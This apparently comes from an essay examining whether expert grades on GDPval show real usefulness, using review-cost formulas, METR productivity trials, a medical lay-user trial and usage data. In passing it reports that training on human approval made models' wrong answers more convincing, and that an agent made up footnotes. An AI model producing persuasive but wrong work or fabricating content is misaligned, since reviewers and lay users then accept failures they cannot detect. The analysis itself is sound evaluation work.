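An expert grade describes a finished deliverable, but an employer usually wants to know how much time or money the AI saves after somebody has checked its work and redone the failures. An ordinary user wants to know whether acting on the work will turn out well. Patwardhan and colleagues used a short formula to estimate the employer's savings for GDPval. Its assumptions are easy to see, so it is a good way to find out when a high grade doesn't mean the work is useful.

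### Try once, then fix it

Suppose a professional gives a task to an AI and reviews the result. If the work is good enough, the professional uses it. Otherwise the professional does the whole task unaided. On average this takes

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the win rate and H is the time a professional needs to do the task. The professional spends R on every task, but spends H only on the share where the AI fails, 1 − w.

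GDPval's 220 public tasks take a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing an AI deliverable takes 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as a professional, so it needed about 4.5 minutes. Its win rate was 39%, almost certainly counting ties. If a professional reviews every deliverable and redoes the 61% of tasks where GPT-5 falls short, the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. The speed-up is then 404 / 360, or about 1.12, compared with 90 when only the working times are counted.

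Trying the AI first saves time only if the work it spares the professional, w × H, exceeds the time spent on the attempt. Review takes 109 minutes and the professional's own work takes 404, so w must exceed 109 / 404, or about 27%, leaving out the model's few minutes. A review costs $86 and the professional's own work costs $361, so the threshold for saving money is about 24%. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, so a professional who tried it first would have needed about 464 minutes on average instead of 404.

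Those win rates are from 2025. GPT-5.5's figure from April 2026 is 84.9%, but OpenAI hasn't said whether experts did the grading. The table assumes that newer models also take 4.5 minutes.

| Minutes per task | GPT-5 (39.0%) | GPT-5.5 (84.9%) | A model that never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's work | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Review | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Redoing failures | 246 | 61 | 0 |
| Total | 360 | 175 | 114 |
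| Speed-up | 1.12 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

Review takes up 30% of the total time with GPT-5 and 62% with GPT-5.5. Even a perfect model would give a speed-up of no more than 3.6 unless reviewing became faster. Reviewing may well be faster in practice, because an adviser who already knows the client would probably need less than 109 minutes. If review took 30 minutes, GPT-5.5's speed-up would be 4.2. At today's win rates, an employer would probably learn more about savings by timing a few reviews than by paying for another round of grading.

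### What the averages hide

The published speed-up of 1.12 comes from multiplying the average failure rate by the average task length. This calculation is correct only if the AI fails equally often on short and long tasks, but GDPval's win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

Suppose half the tasks take 120 minutes and half take 688, for an average of 404. The AI wins 55% of the short ones and 23% of the long ones, for an average of 39%. Redoing the failures takes 0.45 × 120 = 54 minutes for a short task and 0.77 × 688 = 530 for a long one, an average of 292 minutes instead of 246. The total rises to about 405 minutes, which eliminates the saving. But a professional who knows which tasks the AI is good at can try it only on those and save more time than you would expect from the average.

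In the paper's second version of the formula, the professional keeps requesting new drafts until one is satisfactory. This takes 1 / w drafts on average, so the expected time is (M + R) / w. For GPT-5 that is 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39. Patwardhan and colleagues think this understates the speed-up, because a professional would improve the instructions after each failure and get quicker at reviewing.

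But the calculation also assumes that drafts are independent, and when one draft of a task fails, others are more likely to fail too. In APEX-Agents, GPT-5.2 passed 23% of attempts. If its attempts had been independent, at least one of eight would have passed on 88% of tasks, but the actual figure was 40%. A professional who keeps asking for new drafts of a task the model can't do has to review each one.

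Neither version includes the time it takes to write the request. GDPval's requests come with the full context and the right files, which a professional handing over part of their own work has to prepare first. For a task that takes an hour, this preparation could use up most of the gain.

### How bad the losses were

The formula counts every loss as work that the professional must redo from scratch. This is too pessimistic, because a deliverable can lose to a colleague's and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate how serious GPT-5's losses were. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". The last column of the table applies these shares to GPT-5's 61% loss rate.

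| Rating of a losing deliverable | Share of losses | Share of all GPT-5's deliverables |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic if used | 3% | 2% |
| Bad and unfit for use | 26% | 16% |
| Acceptable, but weaker than the human's | 48% | 29% |
| Better than the human's after all | 23% | 14% |

On these figures, about 18% of GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use. If all the ones that won or tied were usable, the usable share was 82%, and using that in the formula instead of 39% raises GPT-5's speed-up from 1.12 to about 2.2. That increase is nearly as large as the gain from replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5, but part of it comes from giving the client acceptable but weaker work on about three tasks in ten.

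Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes. That cost can be large enough to change the result. Trying GPT-5 first saved about $54 per task. About 1.8% of deliverables were catastrophic, so if the reviewer let all of them through, an average loss of $3,000 would cancel the saving. If the reviewer caught nine in ten, the average loss would have to be about $30,000, which is less than the value of the tax exclusion that Anna could lose.

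### A reviewer who accepts bad work

Both versions of the formula assume that the reviewer catches every failure. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches only a share c of them. The expected time becomes

expected time = M + R + c × (1 − w) × H

and the reviewer accepts a share (1 − c) × (1 − w) of all deliverables even though they are failures. The catch rates in this table are invented, as is the lay user's ten-minute review.

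| Reviewer | Failures caught | Speed-up, GPT-5 | Failures accepted, GPT-5 | Speed-up, GPT-5.5 | Failures accepted, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless expert | 100% | 1.12 | 0% | 2.3 | 0% |
| Good expert | 90% | 1.20 | 6% | 2.4 | 1.5% |
| Lay user | 20% | 6.3 | 49% | 15 | 12% |

The reviewer who misses the most failures gets the largest speed-up, because nobody spends time fixing a failure that goes unnoticed. A company that measured only time would therefore conclude that untrained staff should approve the AI's work.

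The lay user also benefits most from a better model, since the share of accepted failures falls from 49% to 12%. This assumes a better model's failures are as easy to spot as the old model's. They may be harder to spot, as happened when training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing.

The most serious failures are not always the easiest for a lay user to see. Patwardhan and colleagues' examples of "bad" work include rambling nonsense and irrelevant answers, which anyone would reject. Their examples of catastrophic work include insulting a customer, which anyone would notice, and giving the wrong diagnosis, which a patient might not. A lay user could therefore catch most of the bad deliverables and still miss some of the worst ones. GDPval's severity ratings would be more useful to a company with lay customers if the experts had also recorded whether a customer could have seen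 the fault.

The last row doesn't quite fit Anna's situation, because she can't do a tax adviser's work herself when the AI fails. If she notices something is wrong, she has to pay an adviser or do without the advice. That gives her another reason to accept the memo she has.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

A formula like this can only estimate savings, but researchers can measure them by deciding at random when people may use AI and comparing the results. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, did this with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

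Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%. For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had needed about 80 minutes but had actually needed about 119. They were experts judging their own work, but a developer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

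The trial measured everything that the GDPval formula leaves out, including the time spent writing instructions, waiting for the tool and correcting its code in a large project with high standards. The developers also knew their projects very well, so they were quick without AI and hard for it to help. Willison, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, notes that the one developer with more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor, a coding tool used in the trial, did get faster, though a single case isn't enough to tell whether practice was the reason.

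### Why the follow-up trial was harder to run

The tools have improved a great deal since then. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
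| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI.

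If developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up, the measured benefit is too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of 100 minutes each, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take 700 minutes without AI and 600 with it, and the measured saving is only 14%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. It also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven away developers who would otherwise have put up with working without AI.

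*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers seem to have some idea of where AI helps, even if they overestimate how much. The larger speed-up on these tasks supports METR's concern, since developers were most likely to withhold them.

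A developer who turns down paid work rather than do it without AI clearly values the tool. But that refusal doesn't measure time saved, because the developers in the first trial valued AI too. They may value it partly because it makes the work less tiring, which is a real benefit but doesn't get the code finished sooner.

### Other ways to measure the speed-up

Self-reported estimates are much higher. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time that METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial involved different people, and value is different from speed, so the two results could both be right. But the developers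 in the trial were so wrong about how AI affected their speed that the survey is weak evidence about the size of the gain.

Records of people's sessions with an AI avoid some of these errors of memory. Using transcripts from seven of its technical staff, METR (2026) estimated that they finished tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with the coding agent Claude Code as they would have without it. METR calls this a soft upper bound on their real gain, because people take on different tasks when they have an agent. Someone may use the agent to make a chart in ten minutes that would otherwise have taken two hours, a 12-fold speedup, but they might never have made it without the agent.

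Giving everyone the same task prevents people from choosing tasks that suit the AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8. Nobody worked without AI, so the figure shows how much more a better model helped than one that was already good. The result was also easy to measure, because judging a script's running time doesn't require an expert. The same design would work for a tax memo, but experts would have to grade every memo.

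### Faster work that waits for review

Even a real saving for one worker may not increase what the company produces. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in work at firms that had just adopted them with changes elsewhere over the same period.

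Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the amount of software produced rose by less. For agents, Chen and Stratton attribute this gap to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. If a team's developers go from writing 20 changes a week to 30, but its reviewers can handle only 20, the team still releases 20 until it hires more reviewers or the reviewers lower their standards.

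The GDPval formula treats review time as a fixed 109 minutes, however many deliverables arrive. In a real firm, few people can judge the work, and the AI adds to their queue. Chen and Stratton couldn't randomly assign AI to firms, so other changes at the firms that adopted it may explain part of their result. The result still fits the formula well, because review is the largest part of the remaining time once a model wins often.

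### Medical advice with a lay user in between

A model's usefulness can fall much further short of its ability when the user is a lay person. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomized trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read medical scenarios and had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

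| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either question. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't adopt a correct suggestion from the model. A grader who read the answers the models gave when tested alone would have seen neither problem, because the researchers gave the models the complete scenario in those tests.

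The gap was far smaller for the course of action, which matters more to a patient's safety than the name of the condition. This was mainly because the models weren't very good at choosing one themselves. The participants were also imagining symptoms rather than feeling them, and all three models are now old. A current model might ask about the missing symptoms, but the trial can't show how much that would help. It does show that claims about lay users have to be tested with lay users. Anna would face a similar problem, since she would have to know which facts about her condo to tell the AI.

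### Whether better scores lead to more use

If expert grades measure something that matters at work, businesses should use a model more after its grades improve. OpenAI economists Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar examined this in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), weekly requests to OpenAI's large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026, while all requests rose 1.4-fold.

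They then compared 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and sales. The share of requests that went to large reasoning models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, with a correlation of 0.34.

Differences in GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth (the square of the 0.34 correlation). That estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 19 departments. A rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.69, and if there were no link, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 15% of the time. The real link could also be stronger than 0.34, because gains on a handful of tasks per occupation are a noisy measure, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero.

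Comparing growth with growth is better than comparing levels because it removes lasting differences between departments. For example, engineers have always used the strongest models more than sales staff have. But the comparison can't remove the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. OpenAI may have improved the model most in the fields where it also released new features or put the most effort into sales, and usage would then have grown there even if nobody had noticed better deliverables.

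Usage also can't show that the work was right. A business that keeps paying gives stronger evidence than a visitor who votes and leaves, because the business has had time to find some of the flaws. But usage can grow even when the work has flaws that customers never notice, such as Anna's missing deadline.

It also matters whether usage is counted in tokens or in deliverables. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (2026) reports that agentic use accounted for 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens in June 2026, and explains that long tasks can need much more computation. A customer's token use could therefore rise tenfold while its useful deliverables only doubled. Mokski and Sarkar conclude from their figures that benchmarks may help forecast usage but leave out other influences on it. That seems right, and such forecasts help a company plan how many chips to buy. But to learn about quality,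 OpenAI would need to know how many deliverables customers kept, corrected or later regretted.

### The case that tests overstate usefulness

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that GDPval fails as an early sign of automation. GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on it, yet AI's effect on the economy remained limited. Epoch AI attributes this to the need for clean, closed-ended tasks, which leave out the messy parts of a job.

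AI's small effect on the economy is the weaker half of this argument. As Patwardhan and colleagues point out, electricity and computers took years or decades to spread as companies changed their procedures. An accurate test of AI's ability would therefore show gains before the economic statistics did, and for a while it would look the same as a test that exaggerates that ability.

The messy parts of a job are better evidence of usefulness. Epoch AI tried having an agent move a finished article from one website to another, which takes a person about two hours of tedious copying. The agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes. GDPval would never include this task, because it needs no professional judgment and depends on other companies' software, yet the article can't appear until somebody has done it. That agent is now old, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2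 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee as recently as November 2026.

Models also fall short on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The same models do very well on long coding tasks that a computer can check. Developers can train a model on thousands of automatically checked tasks, but few people can quickly tell whether a research idea was good.

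In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based forecasts with data from inside AI companies. He measures the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, based on how long they would take a person. His benchmark-based figures are 33 times as long as what OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as what Google saw. The companies chose and scored their tasks differently from the benchmark, which may explain some of the gap. The gap is still too large to ignore, but it concerns automatic tests of coding and research more than expert-graded deliverables.

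### The case that tests understate usefulness

GDPval gives the AI one attempt and no conversation, whereas a real client can ask a question, point out a mistake or send back a draft with comments. In nearly half of the comparisons GPT-5 lost, its work was still acceptable, and a professional could have improved many of those drafts much faster than starting over. Correcting drafts might therefore have saved more than the formula's 11%, even with GPT-5's low win rate.

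How much correction helps depends on the kind of fault. Epoch AI's writer gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on an article over two rounds. The model added the missing charts and links, but new errors appeared, and he would rather have rewritten the piece from scratch. A missing deadline is much easier to fix, since a tax adviser would need to make only one comment. Test designers could measure how much correction helps by having graders send one round of comments and then grade the second draft too.

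A win rate against professionals also doesn't show how useful the work is to people who would never have hired one. A GDPval task costs $361 in professional time on average, and GPT-5 did it for about 76 cents. An employer has a reason to pay the professional when the model's deliverable is worse, but for someone who can't pay $361, the alternative to the model may be a guess, a search engine or nothing.

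This is the best argument that expert grades set the wrong standard, but it assumes that the AI leaves people better off than they would otherwise have been, and that needs testing. In the medical trial it didn't, since the people with a search engine did just as well. Whether today's better models do is still unknown, and win rates don't measure it. Wrong advice can also be worse than none. Without advice, Anna might have put off the sale until she could ask somebody, but a confident memo that omits the deadline gives her no reason to ask.

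The two cases are mostly about different users, so they conflict less than they seem to. A professional can correct the AI's mistakes but has to fit the work into a job full of meetings, private files and other people's software. A lay user has fewer such obstacles and gains more from cheap help, but can't tell which deliverables to reject. The same win rate could therefore understate the AI's value to a tax adviser who knows what to check and overstate it for a client who doesn't.

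### Adding a trial to a graded test

A test designer can support a claim about usefulness by combining expert grading with a small trial. A tax firm could give its advisers 60 client questions and randomly assign which ones they answer with AI. Because the firm chooses the questions, the trial would avoid METR's problem with withheld tasks. Becker and colleagues also suggest short, intensive experiments with higher pay, which should reduce dropout when people have to work without AI.

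The firm would record how long each adviser takes to get a memo ready to send, including the time spent writing the request and fixing the draft. Other advisers would then grade the finished memos blind. Without those grades, the firm couldn't tell whether the advisers had saved time by accepting worse memos.

The designer could also plant flaws in some of the AI's drafts, as in a screening test for graders. The share of these flaws that the advisers catch is a direct estimate of c, which GDPval's formula sets at 100%. Repeating the test with volunteers who have no tax training would show how much protection clients lose when they are the only reviewers.
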